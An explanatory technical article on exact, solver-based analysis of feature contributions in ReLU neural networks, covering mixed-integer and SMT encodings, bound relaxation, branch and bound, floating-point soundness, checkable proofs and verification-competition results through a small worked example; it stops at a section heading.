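# Exact constraint-based analysis of feature contributions in neural network predictions

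## What is being measured: features, constraints and exact answers

Exact constraint-based analysis of feature contributions is a group of methods for working out how much each input feature affects a trained neural network's predictions. The user specifies which inputs are possible. A program then translates the network into a system of equations and inequalities, and a solver answers questions about that system. The answers hold for every input the user has allowed, including untested ones. The methods borrow from mathematical optimisation, formal verification (proving that software or hardware meets its specification) and, more recently, database theory.

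The inputs of a model are its features. A bank's model for loan applications might take in an applicant's age, income and total debt and return a risk score. The debt's contribution to one applicant's score can be defined in several ways. One can ask how fast the score changes when the debt changes a little, how far the score could move if the debt took any other value, or how small a change in debt would shift the score noticeably. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) uses the last of these and defines a feature's contribution as the inverse of the smallest such change. One can also ask whether the debt and a few other features settle the decision whatever values the remaining features take. Shapley values, from game theory, split the score among all the features. These definitions can rank the same applicant's features differently, so a figure for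 "contribution" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

Several of these questions range over infinitely many inputs. Grohe and colleagues write one of them as a formula: for every b′, |F(a, b, c) − F(a, b′, c)| < ε. This means that whatever value the second feature takes, the output stays within ε of its original value. Since b′ can be any real number, no finite list of trials can confirm the formula, and an argument about the structure of F is needed.

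### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

The structure is simplest in a ReLU network. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer of hidden units takes the features as inputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies ReLU to the result. Later layers do the same to the previous layer's outputs, and the output unit takes a weighted sum without ReLU.

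A hidden unit is on for a given input if its output is positive, and off if its output is zero. The input's activation pattern records which units are on and which are off. For a known pattern, every off unit can be replaced with zero and every on unit with its weighted sum. This removes ReLU and reduces the network to one linear formula (strictly speaking, an affine one, since it may include a constant). All inputs with the same pattern share that formula, and together they form a linear piece. The borders between pieces are flat because a unit switches where a linear expression crosses zero. Neighbouring formulas agree along the border, so the output never jumps.

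A network with two features and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

F(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Both features run from 0 to 1, so the inputs fill the unit square. The hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The input to explain is a = (0.8, 0.6), where h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.2. Both units are on, so F(a) = 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. Unit h1 switches on or off along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1, and unit h2 along the diagonal x1 = x2. These diagonals cut the square into four triangles, and F is linear on each.

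| Triangle | h1 | h2 | Inputs | F(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 | x1 + 3x2 − 2 |
| Top | on | off | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 ≤ x2 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 2 |
| Bottom | off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 > x2 | x2 − x1 |
| Left | off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | 0 |

The input a lies in the right triangle.

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a piece in use that do not agree. Some define it by activation pattern, others only by the function the network computes. One of their two-input examples has seven regions by activation pattern but only three distinct linear formulas. In the network above, every pattern has its own formula, so all six definitions give four pieces.

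### Answers without a guarantee

The measure of contribution that takes the least computation is the gradient, the list of slopes at one point. At a it is (1, 3), which is correct for any change that stays inside the right triangle. If x2 falls from 0.6 to 0, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 1.8, but it falls by 1.4 because unit h1 switches off at x2 = 0.2 and the slope drops from 3 to 1. The gradient can also be zero for a feature that affects the output. At (0.2, 0.6) both units are off and both slopes are zero, yet raising x1 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.8.

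Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the slopes are −1 for x1 and 1 for x2 over the first 5/7 of the way to a, and 1 and 3 over the rest. So x1 gets 0.8 × (−5/7 + 2/7), about −0.34, and x2 gets 0.6 × (5/7 + 6/7), about 0.94. These add up to 0.6, the difference between F(a) and F(0, 0), as they should. But with x2 fixed at 0.6, F never falls as x1 rises from 0 to 1, even though a reader would naturally take x1's negative score to mean that increasing x1 lowers the output.

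The same problem arises beyond toy networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies all methods whose scores are complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. Linear scores have the property that, in a model without interactions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's part of the model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the best-known method built on Shapley values, both meet these conditions. For model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only such scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input, or whether it responds to the feature at all. This is because many pairs of models have the same scores but behave quite differently near the input.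 The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, so it does not show that any particular SHAP score misleads, only that a user cannot rule this out from the score alone. The paper also reports failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

Trying many inputs avoids the trouble with baselines, but a sample can miss a small region. In the example, the output drops below −0.95 only in a sliver next to the corner (1, 0) that covers 1/1200 of the square. A thousand uniformly random inputs miss the sliver about 43% of the time, and an analyst would then wrongly conclude that the output never goes so low. A fine grid fixes this for two features, but with fifty features, even ten values per feature make 10^50 combinations.

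Surrogate methods approximate the network with a simpler model. LIME, the best-known of them, fits a model (typically a sparse linear one) to the network's outputs on random variations of the input, gives nearer variations more weight, and reports the coefficients as contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a different weighting yields different attributions, as the example shows. If all the variations lie within 0.1 of a in each feature, they fall in the right triangle and a plain least-squares fit recovers the slopes 1 and 3. The same fit over the whole square gives slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, and predicts an output of −0.33 at (1, 0), where the network's output is −1. Both are correct least-squares fits, but the coefficients don't show how far the network departs from the fitted model, or where. The random choice of variations also makes the attributions somewhat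 unstable, which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists among LIME's drawbacks. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes surrogate explanations as plausible but without formal assurance of fidelity.

The heuristics are still useful because they are quick and run on networks far beyond the reach of exact methods. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the classical exact encodings scale only to small and medium-sized networks. Bilodeau and colleagues advise people who need reliable answers to define the task concretely and then evaluate the model many times on exactly that task. Constraint-based analysis also starts with a concrete task, but it looks for a proof that covers all the allowed inputs at once instead of evaluating the model repeatedly.

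### Stating which inputs count

Such a proof is only as useful as the set of inputs it covers. Left to itself, a solver will happily lower a risk score by making the applicant minus forty years old. An input constraint is a condition, set by the user, on which inputs count, and an input that meets all the constraints is admissible. The common kinds, with examples from a loan application, are these:

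- Ranges: the applicant's age lies between 18 and 100.
- Immutable features: the country of birth keeps its actual value while other features vary.
- Linear relations between features: credit-card debt is a part of total debt, so it cannot exceed total debt.
- One-hot categories: a model often stores marital status as several features that are each 0 or 1, one for single, one for married and so on. They must sum to 1, or the solver will consider applicants who are both single and married.
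- Implications: if the applicant has no job, the number of months in the current job is 0.

Verification tools already have a common format for conditions like these. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the format's new version, in which a user builds conditions from arithmetic comparisons joined by "and" and "or". Such combinations can express every kind of condition listed. The requirement that a feature be 0 or 1 becomes "x = 0 or x = 1", and "if p then q" becomes "p fails or q holds".

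In the example network, the user's constraint is x2 ≤ x1. For instance, x1 could represent total debt and x2 the credit-card part of it, measured on the same scale. The input a satisfies the constraint, since 0.6 ≤ 0.8. The constraint keeps the right and bottom triangles, including their border on the diagonal x1 = x2, and excludes the rest of the top and left triangles. Because x1 − x2 can no longer be negative, the ReLU in h2 has no effect, and the network simplifies to 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2). The constraint also changes the answers. With x2 held at 0.6, lowering x1 on the full square brings the output down to 0 at x1 = 0.4. Under the constraint, x1 can't go below 0.6, where the output is still 0.4.

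### What "exact" covers

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, call an interpretation exact if it rests on a model that is mathematically equivalent to the network. Constraint-based analysis requires the same equivalence through an exact encoding, which is a system of constraints whose solutions are precisely the input-output pairs of the trained network. It also requires an exact answer to the user's question about those pairs. "Exact" therefore applies only to the trained function and the question, given the user's constraints.

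Solvers often treat a trained network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic and rounds after each operation. Roy and colleagues count this mismatch among the defects of the old VNN-LIB format, which gave users no way to specify real or floating-point numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the differences between the two can be large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. An answer that depends on a margin of a few billionths holds for the mathematical function but may fail for the program that the bank runs.

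How the network got its weights is out of scope. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) likewise focuses on the learned model and not the learning process. An exact result about the learned function may not hold for the world, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows with a two-feature example. Let Y be the quantity to predict, let X2 be noise unrelated to Y, and let X1 = Y − X2. The best linear model is X1 + X2, which recovers Y perfectly. An exact analysis of this model finds that X1 and X2 matter equally, with a slope of 1 each. This is right about the function but would be badly wrong about the world, since X2 carries no information about Y by itself and only cancels the noise in X1. A real change in X2 would leave the model's output unchanged, because X1 would move by the same amount in the opposite direction.

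Haufe and colleagues call such features suppressor variables and argue that they are common in real data. For example, blood pressure might indicate a disease unrelated to age, but a model would still use age to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure over a lifetime. They conclude that explanations based on the model function alone cannot support scientific discovery or the choice of a treatment. This conclusion also applies to exact explanations. A solver can find the change in an applicant's features that gets a loan approved, but that change may leave the applicant just as likely to default.

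Haufe and colleagues also complain that many explanation methods never define the problem they solve, so that whatever LIME outputs becomes the definition of importance. The constraint-based approach does better here because a solver cannot run until someone has specified the question. The user still has to judge whether the question is sensible, since a solver will also give exact answers to poorly chosen questions.

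### What solvers can do, and how hard it is

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle even very large ones efficiently. Finding the largest output within a single linear piece is a linear program. In the right triangle, for example, it means maximising x1 + 3x2 − 2 subject to the inequalities that bound the triangle.

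A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of admissible inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds for all of those inputs or finds a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it always does one or the other. For example, the property might be "the output never falls below −0.95", which a complete verifier would refute for the example network by producing a point near (1, 0).

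Neural network verification is NP-hard in general, as Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a "yes", given the right piece of evidence. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most researchers believe there is none. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the linear regions of a ReLU network is #P-hard, even with a single hidden layer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the pieces of evidence for any problem in NP, rather than just deciding whether one exists.

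The difficulty comes from the number of pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2023) describes a network with one input and four units per layer in which each added layer multiplies the number of pieces by four. Ten layers, or forty units, give more than a million pieces. Solving one linear program per piece works for four triangles but soon becomes impractical, so solvers instead work on a single system that treats each unit's on/off state as an unknown.

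## Writing the network and the constraints as one solvable system

In a ReLU network, each unit's weighted sum and the output are given by linear equations, which a solver can use directly. Only the ReLUs are nonlinear, and encodings of a network differ mainly in how they handle them.

### With the activation pattern fixed

At a = (0.8, 0.6) both hidden units are on, and they stay on as long as their sums don't become negative. On that piece the network amounts to these conditions, with y for the output:

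- h1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and h1 ≥ 0
- h2 = x1 − x2 and h2 ≥ 0
- y = 2·h1 − h2
- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

Maximising or minimising y under these conditions is a linear program. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) used such programs to estimate the distance from an input to the nearest input that a classifier labels differently. They first encoded the whole network with an "or" for every ReLU: either the sum is negative and the unit outputs 0, or the sum is at least 0 and the unit outputs the sum. This encoding is exact, but they considered it intractable to solve, so they searched only the linear piece around the input. That let them analyse a 23-layer image classifier, but they could miss a closer counterexample on a neighbouring piece, in which case the reported distance was too large.

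The small network shows the same effect when x2 is fixed at 0.6 and x1 varies between 0 and 1. The activation pattern of a holds only for x1 ≥ 0.6, where the output ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. Over the full interval, the output ranges from 0 to 0.8, because it is 0 when x1 is 0.4 or less.

### With the pattern left open

To cover all the pieces at once, a mixed-integer encoding gives each hidden unit an extra variable d, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. It also needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the unit's sum z, worked out in advance. When l is negative and u is positive, h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to four inequalities:

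- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·d
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which combines with h ≥ z to give h = z. If d = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then allows only sums that are zero or negative. In each case, the remaining inequality repeats one of the limits. Because d must be a whole number, the result is a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose optimisers such as Gurobi accept.

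On the unit square, both sums in the example lie between −1 and 1. The full encoding is therefore:

- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, h1 ≤ d1, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − d1
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ d2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − d2
- y = 2·h1 − h2
- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and d1 and d2 are each 0 or 1

With x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.6, the system has only one solution. Setting d1 = 0 would require both h1 ≤ 0 and h1 ≥ 0.4, which is impossible, so d1 = 1 and h1 = 0.4. Similarly, d2 = 1 and h2 = 0.2, which gives the correct output, y = 0.6.

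If the limits are too narrow, the system excludes inputs that the user meant to include, without warning, and the answers are wrong. The system stays exact when the limits are too wide, but it takes longer to solve. A unit whose limits have the same sign is always on or always off, so it needs no d.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decide formulas that mix logic with arithmetic, don't use the binary variables. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* how one such verifier, Marabou, stores the network's linear equations and limits in a linear program and its ReLUs in a separate list. For each ReLU, Marabou adds a variable g = h − z, which is zero when the unit is on. To consider the case where the unit is on, it sets z ≥ 0 and g ≤ 0. For the case where it is off, it sets z ≤ 0 and h ≤ 0. Both cases only change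 limits on existing variables and add no equations, which makes the solver faster in practice.

An optimiser can return the smallest and largest outputs directly, while a verifier checks yes-or-no conditions, such as whether some admissible input has an output of −0.1 or less. Repeating the check with different thresholds determines the output range as precisely as the user likes.

### Adding the user's constraints

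The constraint x2 ≤ x1 adds one row to the system and makes it easier to solve, because it raises the lower limit on x1 − x2 from −1 to 0. The solver can then treat unit 2 as always on and drop d2. If x2 is also fixed at 0.6, unit 1 is always on too, and the solver has no ReLU left to handle.

Categorical features need their own binary variables. Each one-hot feature for marital status becomes one of these variables, and another equation requires them to sum to 1.

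An implication becomes an inequality with a large enough constant. Let job be 1 for applicants who have a job and 0 for the others, and let months be the time in the current job, which never exceeds 600. The row months ≤ 600·job forces months to 0 for anyone without a job and leaves everyone else alone. If the condition is numerical, the encoding needs an extra binary variable q. Take the rule that applicants under 25 have at most 9 years of employment, in a population aged 18 or over with at most 60 years of employment:

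- age ≥ 18 + 7·q
- employment ≤ 9 + 51·q

An applicant under 25 cannot have q = 1, so the second row caps employment at 9. At 25 or older, q can be 1, which raises the cap to 60. The same method can encode any "or" between linear conditions, as long as the quantities have finite ranges. An SMT solver accepts the "or" directly and tries each side, as it does with a ReLU.

Many verifiers were built for inputs specified only by a range for each feature, with no constraints relating one feature to another. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe two benchmarks that get around such restrictions by changing the network. One has to compare the output with a linear function of the inputs, which the old VNN-LIB format could not express, so its designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output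 layer. The same method can enforce x2 ≤ x1: the user adds an output equal to x2 − x1 and considers only inputs for which that output is at most 0. The other benchmark needs inputs that are 0 or 1. It lets them range over [0, 1] and adds ReLUs that make a second output positive for any value strictly between 0 and 1. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so requiring it to be at most 0 leaves only those two values.

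Most verifiers compute their limits by working forward from the inputs, so if a constraint is moved to the output, they would not detect in time that unit 2 is always on. VNN-LIB 2.0, the newer format described earlier, reduces the need to move constraints this way. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition were available in this format, and the tools could read most of them.

### Relaxing the system to get bounds

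Trying every combination of the binary variables would mean solving up to 2^k linear programs for k units. Solvers avoid most of this work by computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the output, which are often enough to answer the question without splitting it into cases.

Interval bound propagation, the crudest method, passes a range through each layer. With x2 = 0.6 and x1 in [0, 1], the sum in unit 1 is x1 − 0.4 and lies in [−0.4, 0.6], so h1 lies in [0, 0.6]. The sum in unit 2 is x1 − 0.6 and lies in [−0.6, 0.4], so h2 lies in [0, 0.4]. The output 2·h1 − h2 must be between 2 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0 = 1.2. Both bounds are valid, but the output can't reach either. An output of −0.4 would need h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.4, but h1 = 0 requires x1 ≤ 0.4 and h2 = 0.4 requires x1 = 1. The method allows this combination because it treats h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on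 x1.

Linear relaxation keeps track of that. It lets each d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the mixed-integer program into a linear one. Eliminating d from the four inequalities leaves three: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l). In a plot of h against z, they enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and its upper side is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at l and u. In the example, the upper sides are h1 ≤ 0.6·x1 and h2 ≤ 0.4·x1. The smallest possible output is now −0.16, at x1 = 0.4 with h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.16. The largest is 0.8, the true maximum, at x1 = 1.

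These numbers depend on the limits l and u. If the solver kept the limits of −1 and 1 it had computed for the whole square, the triangles would be larger, and the relaxation would return −0.4 and 1.2, no better than intervals.

| Method (x2 = 0.6, x1 in [0, 1]) | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the piece containing a | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Interval bounds | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Triangle relaxation, limits from the whole square | −0.4 | 1.2 |
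| Triangle relaxation, limits for x2 = 0.6 | −0.16 | 0.8 |
| True range | 0 | 0.8 |

Solving a linear program for every question is slow in large networks. Linear bound propagation gets similar limits by substitution. It replaces each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below it, and the lower line may be s·z for any slope s between 0 and 1. For the lowest output in the example, it puts h1 ≥ s·(x1 − 0.4) and h2 ≤ 0.4·x1 into the formula for y and gets

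y ≥ (2s − 0.4)·x1 − 0.8s.

With s = 0 the right-hand side can fall to −0.4, and with s = 1 to −0.8. With s = 0.2, x1 cancels and the bound is −0.16, which matches the linear program's. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on a graphics processor. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

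### Branching until the bounds meet

The relaxation proves that the output never falls below −0.16, but it cannot prove the tighter bound of −0.1, which also holds. To prove that bound, the solver has to consider separate cases.

The relaxed solution suggests where to start. At x1 = 0.4 it has h2 = 0.16, but the sum in unit 2 is −0.2, so the real unit outputs 0. Running the real network at x1 = 0.4 gives an output of 0. The true minimum therefore lies between −0.16 and 0, and the solver splits on unit 2 to narrow this down:

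- If unit 2 is off, h2 = 0 and the output is 2·h1, which cannot be negative.
- If unit 2 is on, x1 ≥ 0.6 and h2 = x1 − 0.6. Since h1 ≥ x1 − 0.4, the output is at least 2·(x1 − 0.4) − (x1 − 0.6) = x1 − 0.2, which is at least 0.4.

The lower limit over both cases is 0, and the solver has already found an input with output 0, so 0 is the exact minimum. The solver didn't need to split the problem to find the maximum, because the network actually outputs 0.8 at x1 = 1.

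This procedure is called branch and bound. In a larger network, the solver may have to split each case again on another unit, so the cases form a tree. The solver abandons a branch once the branch's limits rule out any input better than the best found so far. If the user stops the search early, the solver still gives an interval guaranteed to contain the answer.

The choice of unit matters because splitting on unit 1 instead would leave the lower limit at −0.16 in both cases, unless the solver also recomputed the limits on unit 2. If unit 1 is off, x1 is at most 0.4, so the sum in unit 2 is at most −0.2. Unit 2 is then off as well, and the output is 0. If unit 1 is on, the sum in unit 2 lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and the smaller triangle raises the lower limit to 0. Verifiers recompute limits this way because it often fixes several units at once and makes further splits unnecessary.

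A verifier can also split the range of a feature. Cutting x1 at 0.5 and then at 0.75 is enough to prove with plain intervals that the output is never negative, though the upper limit is still 1.05. According to its developers, the verifier PyRAT splits features for smaller problems and units for larger ReLU networks. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of on and off states is impossible, it records the conflict and avoids that combination in the rest of the search.

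α,β-CROWN handles splits inside its bound propagation, and for smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer formulation that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake published in 2019. Ladner and colleagues found that, as in the year before, the best-performing tools combined branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

### Rounding and tolerances

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, notes that mixed-integer and SMT solvers solve their problems exactly if they have enough time. That is true of the algorithms, but most implementations use floating-point numbers, as does the network. In standard double precision, the example network's output at a is 0.5999999999999998 if the program adds x1 and x2 before subtracting 1, but 0.6 if it subtracts 1 from x1 before adding x2. The statement "the output at a is at least 0.6" is therefore false for the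 first program, although it is true for the second program and the mathematical function.

Optimisers also have tolerances, typically treating a value within about 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. If a unit has u = 1000 and the solver accepts d = 0.00001 as "off", the inequality h ≤ u·d lets the unit output up to 0.01 when it should output 0. With u = 1, this error is a thousand times smaller. Narrow limits therefore improve accuracy as well as speed.

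Judging other people's counterexamples raises the same problem. With x2 = 0.6, the example network's output is never negative, but it is exactly 0 for every x1 up to 0.4. A referee who overlooked violations smaller than 0.0001 would accept each of those inputs as a counterexample to the true statement that the output is never negative. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a tolerance of this kind, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both pass as correct. In 2026, the organisers required inputs to satisfy the constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output was off by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but it could not refute another tool's proof.

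The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN in the main track. These counts are probably too low, because nobody knows the right answer in advance for most instances, and a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample.

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Tsao and Talbot tested verifiers on nine small networks from a benchmark with known answers. They switched off the routines that look for counterexamples by trial and error, to test the provers alone. Running on an ordinary processor, α,β-CROWN reported two false properties as proven, and the graphics-processor version of PyRAT made the same two errors. PyRAT's other version rounds safely, but it finished only one of the nine instances within the five-minute limit.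 Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to floating-point rounding, which is plausible, although the test was small and didn't rule out ordinary bugs. With its usual settings, α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on the full benchmark in the 2025 competition.

Their own solver, JET, represents every number as an interval and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so that the true value cannot slip out. It needs no binary variables, because it applies the function max(0, z) to intervals directly. It also passes information backwards from the output, which can make up for a lot of the looseness of plain intervals. Take the question of whether the example network can output −0.1 or less with x2 = 0.6:

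1. Since 2·h1 − h2 ≤ −0.1 and h1 cannot be negative, h2 is at least 0.1.
2. Unit 2 is therefore on, and x1 − 0.6 ≥ 0.1, so x1 ≥ 0.7.
3. Then h1 is at least 0.3, and by the inequality in step 1, h2 must be at least 0.7.
4. But h2 can never exceed 0.4, so no such input exists.

This settles a question that the triangle relaxation left open, without splitting into cases. When intervals are not enough, JET halves the feature ranges and tries again, and it returns "unknown" if undecided boxes smaller than a millionth remain. With safe rounding, JET made no errors in the test, but it currently solves far fewer instances, only two of the nine.

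### Proofs that a second program can check

Another way to guard against errors is to have the verifier produce a proof that a simpler program can check. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. The claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, so Isac and colleagues use a proof that copies the verifier's search tree.

In the example, the claim that no output is −0.1 or less has a tree with two leaves, one with unit 2 off and one with unit 2 on. Each leaf needs only a list of multipliers for combining the constraints into a contradiction. In the "on" leaf, doubling h1 ≥ x1 − 0.4, subtracting the equation h2 = x1 − 0.6 and adding x1 ≥ 0.6 gives y ≥ 0.4, which contradicts y ≤ −0.1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker does the arithmetic, confirms that each leaf gives a contradiction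 and that the leaves cover all the cases, and doesn't rely on the search that found the multipliers being correct.

Proofs for real networks are long because the verifier also has to justify every limit it tightened. Isac and colleagues measured this on ACAS Xu, a standard set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. The average proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Many were unnecessary, either because they justified limits that nothing later in the proof used or because they contributed so little that the contradiction held without them. In the paper's worked example, the constraints miss being satisfiable by 2, and dropping a tightened limit reduces that margin only to 1. Removing both kinds of unnecessary list cut the average proof to about 53,000 lists and the checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took 11% longer.

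Smaller proofs also let the verifier finish more often. The original version solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu questions and ran out of memory on the other 57. Removing only the unused limits raised the number solved to 151. The other 29 runs timed out after five hours, and none ran out of memory. The largest networks in these experiments had 1,750 hidden units. The proof-producing version of Marabou does its own arithmetic in floating point, and on one ACAS Xu question its proof either failed the check or exhausted the memory. Isac and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, though a failed check at least alerts the user that something is wrong.

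The competition doesn't yet require proofs for claims that no counterexample exists, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be useful for Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, which its developers built in two months, mainly by having the language model Claude write the code. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for it, but users have little other evidence that its answers are correct.

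### How large a network can be

The annual competition gives the best evidence of what verifiers can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main-track benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main-track benchmarks, with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%).

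That figure flatters the field somewhat. Almost a third of the instances came from one benchmark of text classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. A deliberately simple entry, which looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without any branching, solved 46% of the total. Results for individual benchmarks vary more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by the best tool |
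|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Image generation for driving | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Seven-layer image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
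| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu questions, some runs took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The simple entry without branching solved only half.

Difficulty depends more on how many units can switch within the admissible inputs than on the number of parameters. The image-generation networks are huge, but they have only five inputs, each confined to a small range. The benchmark Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove. The image-classifier benchmarks mostly allow tiny changes to a picture, so many units never switch. Questions about feature contributions tend to let more units switch. For example, letting an applicant's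 age run from 18 to 100 can switch far more units than changing a pixel's brightness by 1/255. The control-system benchmark is a closer match to these questions, since its properties cover every possible state of the system, and its networks are small.

Some networks remain hard to verify even after training designed to make proofs easier. For six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties, and 5% of the runs timed out. Widening one of the networks raised its share of timeouts from 7% to 14%, while widening another made no difference. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are even harder. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark used networks with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because larger ones would have been too difficult to verify.

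## Contribution as the smallest change or the largest effect

Once a network and its constraints form a system that a solver can handle, a user can measure a feature's contribution in two opposite ways. The user can choose a meaningful change in the output and find the smallest change in the feature that produces it, or let the feature take any admissible value and find the largest resulting change in the output.

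### The smallest change that matters

Grohe and colleagues define contribution by the smallest change. For an input a, a feature and a threshold ε, they find the smallest positive r such that raising or lowering the feature by r, with the other features fixed, moves the output by more than ε. The feature's contribution is 1/r. If no admissible change moves the output that much, the natural value is 0.

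In the example network, the output at a = (0.8, 0.6) is 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 it has to reach 0.1 or 1.1. Raising x1 to 1 only brings it to 0.8. When x1 falls, the output drops by 1 per unit until x1 = 0.6 and by 2 per unit after that, and it reaches 0.1 at x1 = 0.45. The smallest change is therefore 0.35, and the contribution of feature 1 is about 2.86. For feature 2, the output changes by 3 per unit in both directions, so the smallest change is 1/6 and the contribution is 6. The gradient gives the right answer for feature 2 but not for feature 1, where its slope of 1 gives a smallest change of 0.5 instead of 0.35.

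Under the constraint x2 ≤ x1, varying x1 only moves the output between 0.4 and 0.8. The output is therefore never 0.5 away from 0.6, so the contribution of feature 1 drops to 0. The contribution of feature 2 remains 6, because x2 = 0.6 ± 1/6 stays below 0.8.

The published formula requires the output to move by strictly more than ε, so no smallest r exists for a continuous network. At r = 0.35 the output moves by exactly 0.5, which is not enough. Every r slightly above 0.35 is enough, but there is always a smaller r, still above 0.35, that also works. Replacing "more than" with "at least" fixes this small defect, and the figures above use the corrected definition.

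The choice between "at least" and "more than" can also change the contribution substantially. As x1 falls, the output reaches its minimum of 0 at x1 = 0.4, so it moves by at most 0.6. With a threshold of 0.6, "at least" gives feature 1 a contribution of 1/0.4 = 2.5, while under "more than" no change qualifies and the contribution is 0. Rounding can also produce a zero under "at least", because if a program computes the output at a as slightly less than 0.6, that output cannot fall by 0.6. An analyst who gets an unexpected zero should try a slightly lower threshold.

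The measure also depends on units. If a bank records debts in cents instead of dollars, the smallest change becomes a hundred times larger and the contribution a hundred times smaller, even though the applicant is the same. Comparing age with debt therefore requires a common scale, such as each feature's change as a share of its admissible range. Both features in the example run from 0 to 1, so they are already comparable.

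### How far one feature can move the output

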